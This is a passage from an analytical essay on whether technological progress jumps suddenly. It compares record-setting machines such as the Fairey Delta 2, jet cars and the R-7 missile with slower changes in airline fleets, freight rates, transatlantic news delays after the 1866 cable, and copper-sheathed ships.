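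Altitude records for aircraft were similarly close together in the 1930s. According to TIME's *aeronautics highest*, the French pilot Gustave Lemoine reached 45,264 feet in 1933, only about 3 percent above the previous record, held by a British pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Race for the Stratosphere* recounts that Italy's air force had never seriously pursued records until it claimed this one in April 1934. The Italian effort also had a determined sponsor, but rivals were already close to the limit, so the new record of 47,354 feet was only about 5 percent higher than Lemoine's.

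The Fairey Delta 2 raised the air speed record by 38 percent, even though others were competing for it. Its sponsor was the Ministry of Supply, the British department that bought military aircraft. Britain was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, and the ministry wanted an aircraft for studying flight near and above the speed of sound. Fairey built only two, each with one seat and no combat role, so the designers could ignore most of what a fighter needs. The previous record holder, the American F-100 Super Sabre, was a fighter in regular production.

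The Fairey Delta 2's record lasted only 21 months, though the jump looks like a sponsor exploiting slack. In December 1957 an American F-101 Voodoo, another production fighter, reached 1,207 mph. The Fairey Delta 2 had reached speeds only a little before ordinary fighters were going to reach them anyway, whereas ordinary ships took much longer to catch up with the *Great Eastern*. The 19 years mostly reflect how slowly the record had been rising before.

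The rules also created part of the gap between the official record and what aircraft could already do. In December 1953 an American rocket plane flew at about 1,600 mph, but the flight didn't count because a bomber had carried the plane into the air. The Fairey Delta 2 later flew much faster than the official record of 822 mph after taking off under its own power, so its flight counted.

Transatlantic crossings give a rough comparison between periods of more and less competition. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, and from 1841 to 1909 the only discontinuity of ten years or more was the steamship *Oregon*'s ten-year jump in 1884. In the later age of aircraft, a fast crossing was less of a goal. AI Impacts takes the contrast as weak support for the idea that jumps are more common in metrics that get less attention. The support is weak because aircraft and steamships differ in many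 other ways. One later case does suggest that a much faster crossing was possible years before it was made. The US Air Force had flown the SR-71 since the 1960s but didn't use one to set a transatlantic record until 1974. That record beat Concorde's by about half, a jump of 21 years.

### Jet cars and fast trains

In the early 1960s there was plenty of room to raise the land speed record, which had barely moved since John Cobb drove at 394 mph in 1947. Jet engines were available, but the international motor sport federation required a car's engine to drive its wheels, and a jet engine pushes the car directly. In 1963 Craig Breedlove, an American driver backed by the tyre company Goodyear and the oil company Shell, reached 407 mph in a three-wheeled car with a surplus military jet engine. The federation refused to recognise it as a car record. After a confused period with three different land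 speed records, the federation and its motorcycle counterpart agreed in December 1964 to accept any vehicle running on wheels, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*.

In October 1964, with the record already far above the old trend, three drivers in jet cars took turns raising it at the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah. The two steps that AI Impacts counts as discontinuities, of 12 and 13 years, took it from 413 to 469 mph in less than two weeks. Breedlove added another 58 mph two days later. That step was bigger than either, but AI Impacts doesn't count it as a discontinuity because it had by then raised its estimate of the pace of progress from 1.8 to 164 mph a year.

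Goodyear and its rival Firestone, which backed another of the drivers, got publicity for their tyres. The cars were useless for anything else because they needed miles of flat salt to run on and parachutes to stop. These jumps happened despite competition because a new kind of engine had suddenly created more room for improvement than the rivals could use up at once. They were still raising the record in November 1965, when it reached about 601 mph. The remaining jumps, of 25 and 13 years, came in 1997, when a British jet car, ThrustSSC, set two records within three weeks. Nobody had set a new record since 1983, so one team again had plenty of room to improve on it.

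Trains show how far a record can exceed the best regular service. On 3 April 2007 a French test train reached 574.8 km/h (357 mph) on a new high-speed line east of Paris. The national railway ran the project jointly with the track owner and the manufacturer Alstom. Their engineers shortened the train to five vehicles, fitted larger wheels and raised the voltage in the overhead wire. When the line opened to passengers two months later, its trains ran at up to 320 km/h (199 mph). Chinese passenger trains have run at up to 350 km/h between Beijing and Shanghai since 2017, still far below the French record.

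Physics explains much of the difference. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Going from 320 to 574.8 km/h therefore takes about

$$\left(\frac{574.8}{320}\right)^3 \approx 5.8$$

times as much power against the air, and over three times as much energy for each kilometre. A railway can pay for that once. It would be an odd way to run a timetable.

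Yet the 2007 record was not a discontinuity. French test trains had reached 331 km/h in 1955 and 515.3 km/h in 1990, an average gain of about 5.3 km/h a year. At that rate, the further gain of 59.5 km/h would have taken about 11 years, and it took 17. The earlier records also came from special test runs, so the trend already included the effect of such runs. A stunt puts a record well above ordinary service, but it produces a jump only if it far exceeds earlier stunts.

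Magnetically levitated trains have gone faster still. One reached 603 km/h in Japan in 2015, though it does not count toward the record for trains on wheels.

### Jumps that come from a threshold

Some of the largest jumps have a different cause. A machine may improve steadily for years without affecting a record because it lacks some other quality the record requires. When it finally qualifies, the record reflects all the earlier progress at once.

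The 1919 flight across the Atlantic is the best example. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 mph (26 knots), roughly as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and by the time aircraft had the range of about 1,600 miles needed for a non-stop crossing, they were far faster than any ship.

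Between 1903 and the crossing, the relevant speed rose from 26 to 106 knots, an average gain of 5 knots a year. The liner record had risen by only 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, the 80-knot gain would have taken about 361 years. The table shows 351 years because it subtracts the ten years since the last liner record. Although the jump is enormous compared with the trend for ships, it is unremarkable for aircraft.

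Sponsors still mattered. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered £10,000 for the first non-stop Atlantic flight, and several teams prepared to attempt it as soon as the war was over. The manufacturer Vickers entered Alcock and Brown in one of its bombers, carrying extra fuel instead of a military load. The fuel extended the bomber's range, but many aircraft of 1919 were faster.

If Alcock and Brown had failed, one of the other competing crews would probably have made the flight soon after. A long delay would have made the jump larger, because the gap between aircraft and ship speeds was growing by almost 5 knots a year. Each year of delay would have added more than 20 years of progress at the liners' old rate. A prize that brings a crossing forward can therefore make the jump smaller.

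Long-range missiles crossed a similar threshold, and here the size of the jump follows largely from physics. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it starts fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the lowest launch speed that covers a distance $R$ comes from firing at 45 degrees. The missile's speed over the ground is then

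$$v_{\text{horizontal}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 1,600-mile Atlantic crossing, that comes to about 6,900 knots. The previous entry in AI Impacts' series was a propeller aircraft of 1945 at 288 knots, and the record had been rising by about 18 knots a year. Even a missile that only just made it across would thus have been some 350 years ahead of trend.

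The Soviet R-7 missile first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* treats the exact speed as uncertain but puts the jump at around 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The jump would have been under a century only if the missile had traveled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 km.

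Missiles did not have to cause a jump in speed, since the R-7 would have changed little if aircraft had reached several thousand knots first. But rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and a missile had to travel at several thousand knots or more to cross the ocean on a ballistic path. As Grace points out, someone who followed both trends could have predicted a large jump.

The R-7 also fits the original argument about sacrifice. The record for speed across the Atlantic required only that the rocket could cover the distance, but a commander might also need a missile ready at short notice. The R-7 took many hours to prepare for launch and needed a huge, exposed launch site, so the Soviet Union deployed only a handful as weapons.

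## What fleets, freight bills and ordinary roads did meanwhile

In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 raised the airspeed record by 310 mph. Between the end of 1955 and the end of 1956, the average speed of US international airlines fell from 245.4 to 244.6 mph. The airline figures come from *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1957* (1957), the yearbook of the Aircraft Industries Association, a trade group. It has a figure for almost every December from 1944, so AI Impacts' formula can be applied to ordinary airliners year by year.

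US domestic airlines averaged 155.6 mph in 1944 and 209.0 mph in 1955, a gain of about 4.9 mph a year. The largest yearly gains were 8 mph, in 1947 and 1954. The 1947 gain put the average about 2.5 years ahead of its trend up to then, the most for any year from 1947 to 1955, while the 1954 gain put it less than a year ahead.

The international airlines came closer to a jump. Their average speed rose from 150.7 to 166.3 mph in 1946, after gaining only 1.5 mph the year before. By the formula, that is a discontinuity of 9.4 years, but the figure means little because the earlier "trend" is a single wartime year. The average could change quickly because the fleet was small and grew by half in a year. During the war the new, larger airliners had gone straight to the military, and the airlines had only 97 aircraft at the end of 1945. A year later they had 147, with half again as many seats in each.

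### What jets did to average speed

According to Spencer's summary, the productive speed of US airliners rose from 138 mph in 1946 to over 400 mph in 1973, but the two figures are measured differently. The first is a DC-3's speed from gate to gate, including time on the ground, while the second covers only time in the air. In Spencer's table of airborne speeds, the rise is from 166 to 415 mph, so speed grew by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 3.

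| Year | Average airborne speed (mph) | Seats per aircraft | Operating cost per available ton-mile (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 166 | 25 | 35.8 |
| 1950 | 218 | 37 | 31.5 |
| 1960 | 235 | 65 | 29.9 |
| 1970 | 403 | 110 | 19.6 |
| 1973 | 415 | 135 | 23.0 |

The speeds for 1946 and 1950 match the Aircraft Industries Association's figures for international airlines, which were faster than domestic ones. The 1960 speed is presumably domestic, because it is lower than the international average for 1955. A fairer trend therefore runs from the domestic average of 155.6 mph in 1944 to 235 mph in 1960, a gain of about 5 mph a year. The first jets had hardly affected the average by then.

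Over the next ten years the average rose by 168 mph. At the old rate, this rise would have taken 34 years, so the formula gives a discontinuity of about 24 years.

Spencer's 403 mph for 1970 may be too high. The same table lists three-engine jets at 364 mph and two-engine jets at 299 mph, which together made up more than half of the jets in service. Weighting every jet equally gives an average of about 375 mph and a discontinuity of 18 years instead of 24. Any 1970 average above about 334 mph would still pass the ten-year threshold.

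But those readings are ten years apart, so the rise may have been gradual. A ten-year discontinuity would have required the average to rise by about 55 mph in a single year, a third of the decade's gain. Jets almost certainly spread too slowly for that.

Passengers who could choose their flight saw a much sharper change. *Commercial Aircrafts*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, lists the DC-7 of 1953 at 555 km/h (345 mph) and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at 897 km/h (557 mph). The list omits Concorde, and its fastest later airliner is the Airbus A380 of 2007, at 1,050 km/h. Among these airliners, speed rose more than twice as much in the five years from the DC-7 to the 707 as in the next half-century.

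Whether the 707 counts as a discontinuity depends on the starting point. It was about 24 years ahead of the trend line from the 1935 DC-3 to the DC-7. But the list also includes a Lockheed Constellation, dated 1943, that was slightly faster than the DC-7, and measured from that plane, the 707 arrived a little late.

### How the jets spread

Pan American placed the first US jet orders in 1955 to protect its lead on ocean routes. TWA competed with it there and had to follow. TWA could also fly its jets coast to coast within the US, so American Airlines had to order some too, and the other large airlines did the same. Spencer repeats one executive's account: "We ordered the jets as fast as we could." The airline asked its engineers and economists to justify the decision only afterwards.

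Regulation intensified this race. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares, discouraged airlines from competing on price, so they competed on aircraft and schedules. American manufacturers were also in a hurry. The Comet, a British jet, had sold well before a design flaw grounded it, and they feared losing the market.

Even so, the jets took more than a decade to become the typical airliner. US scheduled airlines had six at the end of 1958, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1959* (1959). The later counts below add up the jet types in the association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures, 1966* (1966) and *Aerospace Facts and Figures, 1970* (1970), excluding turboprops, which use a turbine to drive a propeller.

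| Date | All aircraft | Jets | Jet share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1958 | 1,731 | 6 | 0.3% |
| January 1964 | 2,079 | 432 | 21% |
| January 1965 | 2,081 | 564 | 27% |
| January 1966 | 2,125 | 725 | 34% |
| January 1968 | 2,452 | 1,344 | 55% |
| January 1969 | 2,586 | 1,781 | 69% |
| January 1970 | 2,690 | 2,068 | 77% |

Airlines added 426 jets in the first five years and 437 in 1968 alone, whereas in the simple turnover equation a fleet changes fastest at the start. Early jets needed runways too long for many airports, and smaller models for shorter routes arrived only in the mid-1960s. In 1968, the fastest year in the table, the jet share rose by 14 percentage points. If jets were about 180 mph faster than the aircraft they replaced and flew similar hours, that raised the average speed by about 25 mph. This is roughly five years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of about four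 years. For the average to rise by 55 mph in a year, jets would have had to take over about 30 percent of all flying hours.

Counting aircraft makes the change look slower than it was for passengers. Spencer estimates that a jet had about twice the seats and twice the speed of a piston airliner, so it produced four times as many seat-miles per hour. If a share $s$ of the fleet is jets and every aircraft flies the same hours, their share of all seat-miles is

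$$\frac{4s}{4s + (1-s)}$$

In January 1964, jets made up 21 percent of the fleet but would already have supplied about half of all seat-miles. Their share of seat-miles would thus have grown by an average of 10 percentage points a year, raising the average speed weighted by passengers by very roughly 20 mph a year in the early 1960s. That average would have risen years before the average speed across all aircraft did, but still not in one jump.

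Old aircraft stayed in the fleet alongside the new ones. When the first jets arrived, domestic airlines had 307 DC-3s, a 1930s design. The airline fleet still had 247 in January 1964 and 37 in January 1970.

Airliner size followed a similar course. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with 350 to 425 seats, when most jets had 100 to 170. The average US airliner grew from 110 seats in 1970 to 135 in 1973, which put the average less than three years ahead of its 1960s trend.

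### Why costs are especially hard to move

One fast aircraft can at least set a speed record. One cheap aircraft has much less effect on what flying costs, because that cost is a sum of many inputs and most of them stay the same. Suppose a new design produces a share $w$ of the industry's output. If input $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of total cost, and the design changes spending on that input by a proportion $g_i$, then average cost changes by

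$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} = w \sum_i s_i g_i$$

An engine that burns 20 percent less fuel lowers the cost of a flight by 8 percent if fuel is 40 percent of the total. If the airline that buys it supplies a tenth of the industry's capacity, the industry's average cost falls by 0.8 percent. A rise in wages or landing fees can hide a change that small.

The jets were exceptional because they reduced several costs at once. A crew produced far more seat-miles per hour, and Gordon (1990), in *Commercial Aircraft*, notes that jet engines typically ran at least twice as long between overhauls as piston engines. But pilots won higher pay and shorter hours, and the first jets used a great deal of fuel, which offset some of the savings.

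Gordon's figures for US domestic airlines, adjusted here for general inflation, show no sudden fall in costs when the jets arrived.

| Period | Operating cost per available seat-mile (change per year) | Average fare per passenger-mile (change per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–52 | −5.0% | −1.3% |
| 1952–57 | −3.8% | −3.4% |
| 1957–62 | −0.7% | +2.2% |
| 1962–67 | −4.7% | −5.1% |
| 1967–72 | −3.7% | −2.5% |

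Costs fell by about 4.4 percent a year in the last decade of piston aircraft and by about 3 percent a year over the next fifteen years. In the five years when the first jets entered service, costs fell by less in total than they had in an average year of that last piston decade.

Fares rose faster than inflation before 1962 and then fell quickly. Between 1957 and 1967 they fell by about 14 percent overall, a drop that would have taken about six years at the previous decade's rate. A researcher who started in 1962 would find a discontinuity of more than 25 years in the same data, but most of it would be fares catching up with the earlier trend.

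These figures also leave out part of what passengers gained. Gordon treats a seat-mile as the same product throughout, although jets roughly halved travel times and made flights smoother and safer.

Spencer's figures for cost per ton-mile of capacity are more favourable, falling from 29.9 to 19.6 cents between 1960 and 1970. Adjusted for inflation with Gordon's price index, the cost fell about 7 percent a year, compared with 3 percent in the 1950s. Applied to readings ten years apart, the formula gives a discontinuity of about 15 years. If the fall had been spread evenly over the decade, each year's discontinuity would have been only about a year and a half.

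The disagreement with Gordon is large. One likely reason is that ton-miles include cargo space, which grew quickly in the 1960s. Spencer's figures also include international airlines, while Gordon's are domestic. Either way, the evidence points to a fall over many years.

The 747 and the other wide-bodied jets did not bring the further large saving that many airlines had expected. They were no faster than the older jets, and a wide body takes more power to push through the air. Maintenance cost about $65 an hour for each 747 engine in 1973, against about $11 for an engine on the older 707. Traffic also stopped growing just as the new aircraft arrived, so more than half of their seats flew empty. American Airlines took 8 of its 16 747s out of service. The industry's cost per ton-mile rose from 19.6 to 23.0 cents between 1970 and 1973, about as fast as prices in general.

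### Can competition force a quick change?

Costs might still fall quickly if a cheaper design drives everyone who doesn't copy it out of business. Jets are a good test because airlines eagerly copied each other's orders, and the Aerospace Industries Association gave jet economies as a main reason for the industry's rising profits in 1965.

The difficulty is that an airline has already paid for its old aircraft. Let $v$ be the cost of running an old aircraft per seat-mile, $c$ the running cost of a new one, $k$ the yearly cost of the money tied up in the new one, and $r$ the same for whatever the old one would fetch if sold. Replacement pays only if

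$$c + k < v + r$$

Suppose the old aircraft costs 3 cents per seat-mile to run, and the new one costs 2 cents plus 1.2 cents for capital. If the old aircraft has almost no resale value, keeping it is cheaper. A better new design lowers the old aircraft's resale price, which makes $r$ smaller. DC-7s that had cost around $2 million in the mid-1950s were worth about $100,000 by 1962. US airlines still had 92 of them in January 1966.

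Rival airlines could also disagree about whether an improvement was worth buying. In the early 1960s the engine maker Pratt & Whitney offered a modification that gave early jets more power and much lower fuel consumption. American Airlines converted its whole fleet for $50 million, while United decided that the saving didn't justify the cost. United later had to ground its unmodified aircraft when fuel rose from 11 to 38 cents a gallon.

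The airlines weren't mainly trying to cut costs, either. They ordered jets because passengers would prefer them, and Spencer calls the low operating costs one of the "happiest surprises". Firms free to compete on price might have replaced their fleets sooner. But even though competition made jets almost impossible to avoid, they took eleven years to reach three-quarters of the fleet. The objection is right that copying can greatly reduce costs, but the example of jets gives little support to the idea that costs will fall suddenly.

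### Merchant ships and the price of freight

The *Great Eastern* affected the average steamship even less than the first jets affected the average airliner. Steamships on the United Kingdom's register averaged about 142 net tons in 1850, 227 in 1860 and 350 in 1870. The averages are low because the register included tugs and coastal vessels, and net tonnage excludes the space for engines and coal.

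About 2,000 steamships were on the register in 1860. Even if the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world, counted at its full 22,990 tons, it would have raised the average by only about 11 tons. Without it, the average had been growing by about 7 tons a year, so the increase equalled at most a year and a half of ordinary growth.

Average tonnage kept rising after the *Great Eastern* failed commercially, reaching about 520 tons in 1880 and 780 in 1900. No decade's average was more than about six years ahead of a straight line through the earlier readings. Shipowners were building somewhat larger steamships and many more of them, while the *Great Eastern*'s record for length stood until 1899.

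An ocean freight rate, the price of carrying a ton of cargo, is even harder for one owner to change. An owner whose ship is cheaper to run has no reason to charge much less than the going rate, and usually keeps the difference as profit. The rate falls only when there are enough cheap ships to drive the expensive ones out of the trade. British merchant ships totalled about 4.7 million tons in 1860. The *Great Eastern*, which wasn't cheap to run, made up at most half a percent of that.

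Economic historians disagree about what eventually brought freight rates down. Douglass North argued in 1968 that most of the productivity gains in ocean shipping between 1600 and 1850 had little to do with new technology. As piracy declined, merchant ships could sail with fewer guns and smaller crews, and better-organised trade shortened their waits in port for cargo. North's index of freight rates on American exports fell well before steamships became important in ocean shipping.

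Knick Harley replied in 1988 that this early fall came largely from cotton. American shippers had learned to compress cotton into denser bales, so a ship could carry more by weight, and the rate per pound fell even if running the ship cost as much as before. Harley's inflation-adjusted index for British trades showed little lasting change from 1740 to 1840, then fell about 70 percent by 1910. On this account, metal hulls and steam engines were the main cause of the later fall.

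Harley's account fits the timing of the large nineteenth-century fall better because it relies less on one cargo. North's explanation could still hold for earlier centuries, when the danger of attack forced merchants to pay for guns and extra sailors. Both explanations describe gradual changes. Navies suppressed piracy over generations, and owners replaced wooden sailing ships one at a time.

A fall of 70 percent in seventy years is about 1.7 percent a year, too gradual for anyone paying a freight bill to notice a jump. The change could still count as a discontinuity under the formula because the earlier trend was so flat. If rates had previously been falling by 0.1 percent a year, the first year at the new pace would be a discontinuity of 16 years.

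### Ordinary roads

The land speed record rose from 394 mph in 1947 to about 601 mph in 1965. Freely moving traffic on main rural roads in the United States sped up from roughly 50 mph around 1950 to roughly 60 in the early 1970s, as drivers got better cars and new highways. Morning traffic in central London slowed from about 13 mph in the late 1960s to about 10 around 2000, by which time the land speed record was 763 mph.

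The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the average new car or light truck took around 15 seconds to reach 60 mph in the early 1980s and about 8 seconds by 2020, an improvement of less than a fifth of a second a year. A ten-year discontinuity would have required the average across all manufacturers' sales to fall by nearly two seconds in a single model year.

Little of this acceleration turned into faster journeys. An airliner's speed depends mostly on the aircraft, but a car in traffic can go only as fast as the car in front. Adding one very fast car to a queue therefore raises the average speed by even less than it would if the vehicles moved independently, and not at all if the driver can't overtake.

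## When typical practice jumps: cables, canals, single-owner fleets and laws

Average airliner speeds, freight rates and traffic speeds mostly changed gradually, but the usual delay of commercial news between Liverpool and New York fell suddenly. It dropped from about ten working days to little more than one after the *Great Eastern* finished laying a lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic in July 1866.

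The record for message speed jumped too, by more than any record for ships, cars or aircraft. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the highest speed, in knots, at which any real system could have carried a 140-character message across the ocean. The first cable, in August 1858, was a discontinuity of 2,085 years, and the 1866 cable was one of 1,335 years. The group took its data from various online sources and has not checked them thoroughly.

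A rough calculation comes close to the first figure. The 1858 cable took about ten minutes to transmit a word, so 140 characters, or about 25 words, took around four hours. Over roughly 1,900 nautical miles, that is about 450 knots, when the fastest steamships made about 14. The liner record was rising by 0.22 knots a year, and at that rate the gain would have taken about two thousand years.

Like the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the cable passed a threshold. Businesses in Europe and North America had used telegraphs on land since the 1840s, but that progress could not affect the transatlantic record until a cable reached the other side.

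### Faster mail before the cable

Ordinary news from overseas already travelled much faster in 1860 than in 1820. In *Shrinking the world*, Kaukiainen (2001) measured the change using Lloyd's List, a London newspaper that printed reports of ships arriving at ports around the world. Kaukiainen counted the days between each report leaving the distant port and appearing in the newspaper. On average, this delay fell by about two thirds between 1820 and 1860.

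The table gives six of the routes, using Kaukiainen's figures as they appear in *Across the Oceans* (Laakso 2007), a history of business mail. The last column repeats the 1860 delay because that is the most time an instant telegraph could have saved.

| News to London from | Delay in 1820 (days) | Delay in 1860 (days) | Days saved by 1860 | Most a telegraph could still save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
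| New York | 23 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Barbados | 38 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Buenos Aires | 72 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Valparaíso | 109 | 49 | 60 | 49 |
| Bombay | 121 | 25 | 96 | 25 |
| Calcutta | 128 | 35 | 93 | 35 |

On four of these six routes, better mail had saved more days by 1860 than the telegraph could save afterwards. Kaukiainen reaches the same conclusion for most routes.

Several improvements made mail faster. Steamships replaced sailing ships, first on short sea routes and then on longer ones. Mail coaches and scheduled sailing ships, called packets, also became faster until the late 1830s, and railways began to speed up mail within continental Europe in the late 1840s. Mail from India stopped going round Africa. A letter that left Calcutta for Boston in December 1851 went by steamer to Suez, crossed Egypt by donkey, camel and riverboat, and reached Boston 65 days after its writer dated it.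 Governments and companies had to set up each link separately, so the gains came over decades. On the New York route, the delay shrank by about 2 percent a year.

Laakso points out that Kaukiainen's method is limited because it measures only the age of the freshest news. On 25 October 1845 Lloyd's List printed a report from Hong Kong that covered ship movements from 20 June to 26 August. The latest news in it was 60 days old and the earliest was 127, because no ship had brought a report in between.

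If ships leave every $T$ days and take $d$ days to arrive, news that arises at a random moment waits $T/2$ days on average for the next ship. Its average age on arrival is therefore

$$d + \frac{T}{2}$$

Replacing a monthly mail service with a weekly one cuts the average wait from about 15 days to 3.5. Usual delays can therefore fall a lot even if no ship sails faster and the record for the crossing does not change.

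### The failed cable of 1858

The first cable carried about 400 messages before it failed after a few weeks. The first public message, 99 words from Queen Victoria to President James Buchanan, took sixteen and a half hours. The British government saved an estimated £60,000 by telegraphing that two regiments it had been mobilising in Canada were no longer needed to help put down a revolt in India.

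But the cable was too slow for commercial use, and when it failed, people doubted that it had ever worked. The Boston Courier asked, "Was the Atlantic Cable a Humbug?"

The 1858 cable produced the larger of the two jumps in the record, but it had no lasting effect on the usual delay. In 1860 news from New York took ten days to appear in London, about the time a steamship needed. In April 1865 the news of President Lincoln's death still crossed the ocean by steamer, went on by telegraph from Ireland, and appeared in British newspapers after twelve days.

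### What changed in July 1866

Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used the cotton trade between New York and Liverpool to study the effects of the lasting cable. Cotton was so important that the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* printed daily reports on it. These gave the latest prices from across the ocean, the date of those prices and the date they arrived. Steinwender used these dates to calculate how old the latest foreign price was on each of 604 working days from July 1865 to July 1867.

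In the year before the cable, steamships took 7 to 15 days to bring news, and the average delay from Liverpool to New York was 10.03 working days. In the year after, the average was 1.31 working days. Some delay remained because operators had to retransmit messages at several stations and the line occasionally broke down for a few days.

The New York figures from 1820 and 1860 give a rough earlier trend, so AI Impacts' formula can be applied to this average. The result depends heavily on whether the same change is measured as delay or speed.

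| What is measured | Earlier trend | Change in 1866 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, falling by the same number of days each year | −0.325 days a year | −8.7 days | about 26 years |
| Delay, falling by the same percentage each year | −2.1% a year | −87% | about 97 years |
| Speed, in crossings per day, rising by the same amount each year | +0.0014 a year | +0.66 | about 470 years |

The last row is the closest match to the record series because both use speed. These estimates are crude, since the two sources count days differently and cover news travelling in opposite directions, but all three are well above ten years, so typical practice clearly jumped.

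Financial markets provide evidence that doesn't rely on the dates newspapers printed, though a single security is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Hoag (2006), in *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable and Capital Market Information Flows*, examined the daily prices of one security traded in both New York and London and found that the delay between the two markets fell from ten days to none. Before the cable, prices had followed the news so closely that Hoag could work out steamship crossing times from them. Fessenden (2018), in *The Great Telegraph Breakthrough of 1866*, reports that the gap between the two cities' prices for New York and Erie Railroad shares fell from 5–10 percent to 2–3 percent.

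The effects on trade were smaller than the effect on news. While the delay in news fell by 87 percent, the average gap between cotton prices in Liverpool and New York fell by 35 percent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound. New York's cotton exports to Liverpool rose by 37 percent. Steinwender estimates the total efficiency gain at 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports.

The American Civil War had ended only months before the data begin, so a recovering cotton market might explain some of this. To check, Steinwender used chance delays in the news. Weather delayed some steamships before July 1866, and faults interrupted the cable afterwards. In both periods, the two markets' prices moved further apart when the latest news was older, which is good evidence that faster news itself brought the prices together.

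### Why one cable was enough

A fast ship shortens the journey only for the people and goods on board, but one telegram can inform a whole market. Merchants could read Reuter's Telegram, a digest of news and prices, for free in the cotton exchanges' newsrooms. Newspapers then printed the prices for everyone else. If all the merchants in a city rely on the same telegram, whoever runs the cable almost entirely determines the average time news takes to reach them.

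The jump in typical practice required very little traffic. According to PBS's *How the Early Cable Was Used*, the cable carried only about 50 messages a day shortly after it opened. In three months of 1867 it carried 2,772 commercial messages, or about 30 a day, 5 percent of its capacity.

The cable probably did little to shorten the average delay of private messages. The minimum charge in 1866 was about $100, ten weeks' pay for a skilled workman. (PBS gives the rate as $10 a word for at least ten words, while Laakso gives £20 for the first twenty words, nearly the same sum.) Businesses sent about 90 percent of the early telegrams, and nearly everyone else continued to write letters. If one transatlantic message in a thousand went by cable, the average delay of all messages would have fallen from 10 days to 9.99.

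Merchants also kept using the mail, because they needed to send documents, samples and explanations. The Rathbones, a Liverpool trading house, limited the orders in any one telegram to £40,000 in case of mistakes. A year after the cable opened, their New York agent was certain that speculators were falsifying news of corn prices, and wished the cable had never been laid.

Telegram prices fell in steps. The telegraph company halved its rate when 95 percent of its capacity was idle. PBS reports that daily revenue then rose from $2,500 to $2,800, so traffic must have more than doubled. A single seller could halve a market price just by changing its rate. The cut doesn't count as a discontinuity, because the price was too new to have an established trend.

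Competition lowered rates further after a French company laid its own cable in 1869. By Laakso's figures, the rate fell from about 20 shillings a word in 1866 to 4 in 1872 and 1 in 1888. The telegraph became a practical alternative to the mail only slowly, if at all, for most people.

### Copper on ships' hulls

One owner can also change an average by altering many vehicles at once. Weeds and barnacles slow a wooden ship, and shipworms eat its hull. Copper sheets protect against both, because the dissolving metal poisons them. In 1779 the British Navy decided to copper its entire fleet, and covered most of its ships within about three years. By 1790 about 80 percent of the English East India Company's ships had copper hulls.

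The change was fast, but several ships sank after their iron fittings gave way, because copper in seawater corrodes nearby iron. Manufacturers had developed strong enough copper-alloy bolts by 1784. An owner that changes a whole fleet at once also spreads any mistake across it.

In *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830* (2017), the economists Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda measured ships' speeds using a database of some 280,000 daily logbook entries. They calculated how far each ship travelled in a day and compared ships sailing in winds of similar strength, so that they wouldn't mistake a windy year for better technology. They estimated that East India Company ships sped up over the period from 3.4 to 4.4 knots in a moderate breeze, and from 4.5 to 5.9 knots in a fresh breeze.

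At that stage the two economists doubted that copper had caused a sudden jump, because speeds seemed to rise steadily throughout and they found no improvement in light winds, where a smoother hull should help most. They revised this view in *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2018), which describes a jump in the 1780s and attributes it to copper. They estimate that speeds rose by about half in total between 1750 and 1830, and credit the rest of the gain to better sails, rigging and hulls. The later estimates are better for detecting a jump because they allow for uneven change, whereas the 2017 regressions fitted a straight line through the whole period.

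The jump was probably modest. Solar and Hens (2016), in *Ship speeds during the Industrial Revolution*, estimate that copper made East India Company ships about 11 percent faster, which would cut sailing time by about 10 percent. Voyages to Asia became a quarter to a third shorter between the 1770s and the 1820s. Copper contributed to this more by removing the need to stop near the Cape of Good Hope than by increasing speed.

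In a moderate breeze, the 11 percent gain was about 0.4 knots, or about 34 years of progress at the 2017 estimates' average pace of 0.012 knots a year. If a fleet took ten years to adopt copper, it would be only about two years ahead of trend after the first year, whereas a single owner who did it in three would be about ten years ahead, just enough for a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

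Other fleets show that control over many ships doesn't guarantee a jump. The British Post Office's Atlantic mail packets were all coppered in the 1780s, yet Kelly and Ó Gráda found no drop in their crossing times during that decade. The Dutch East India Company also controlled a large fleet but didn't send out a fully coppered ship until 1791, and its ships sailed to Asia as slowly in 1790 as in 1600.

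The British slave trade does not fit easily with the idea that quick changes need a single decision-maker. Its ships had many separate owners, but by the 1790s nearly all of them had copper sheathing. Solar and Rönnbäck (2015), in *Copper sheathing and the British slave trade*, estimate that the copper made the ships about a sixth faster and roughly halved the death rate among the captives. The owners profited from selling the survivors, and the copper may have paid for itself in a single voyage.

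Adopting copper was also much easier than buying a jet airliner, because an owner could keep the ship. The work cost about £1 per ton, around 7 percent of the price of a new vessel. Wooden sheathing, the older protection, lasted only about five years, so owners regularly had to choose new sheathing. Separate owners can change an average quickly when they share a strong incentive and don't have to replace much. In British coastal shipping, where the incentive was weaker, the share of ships with metal sheathing rarely exceeded 10 percent.

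### The Suez Canal

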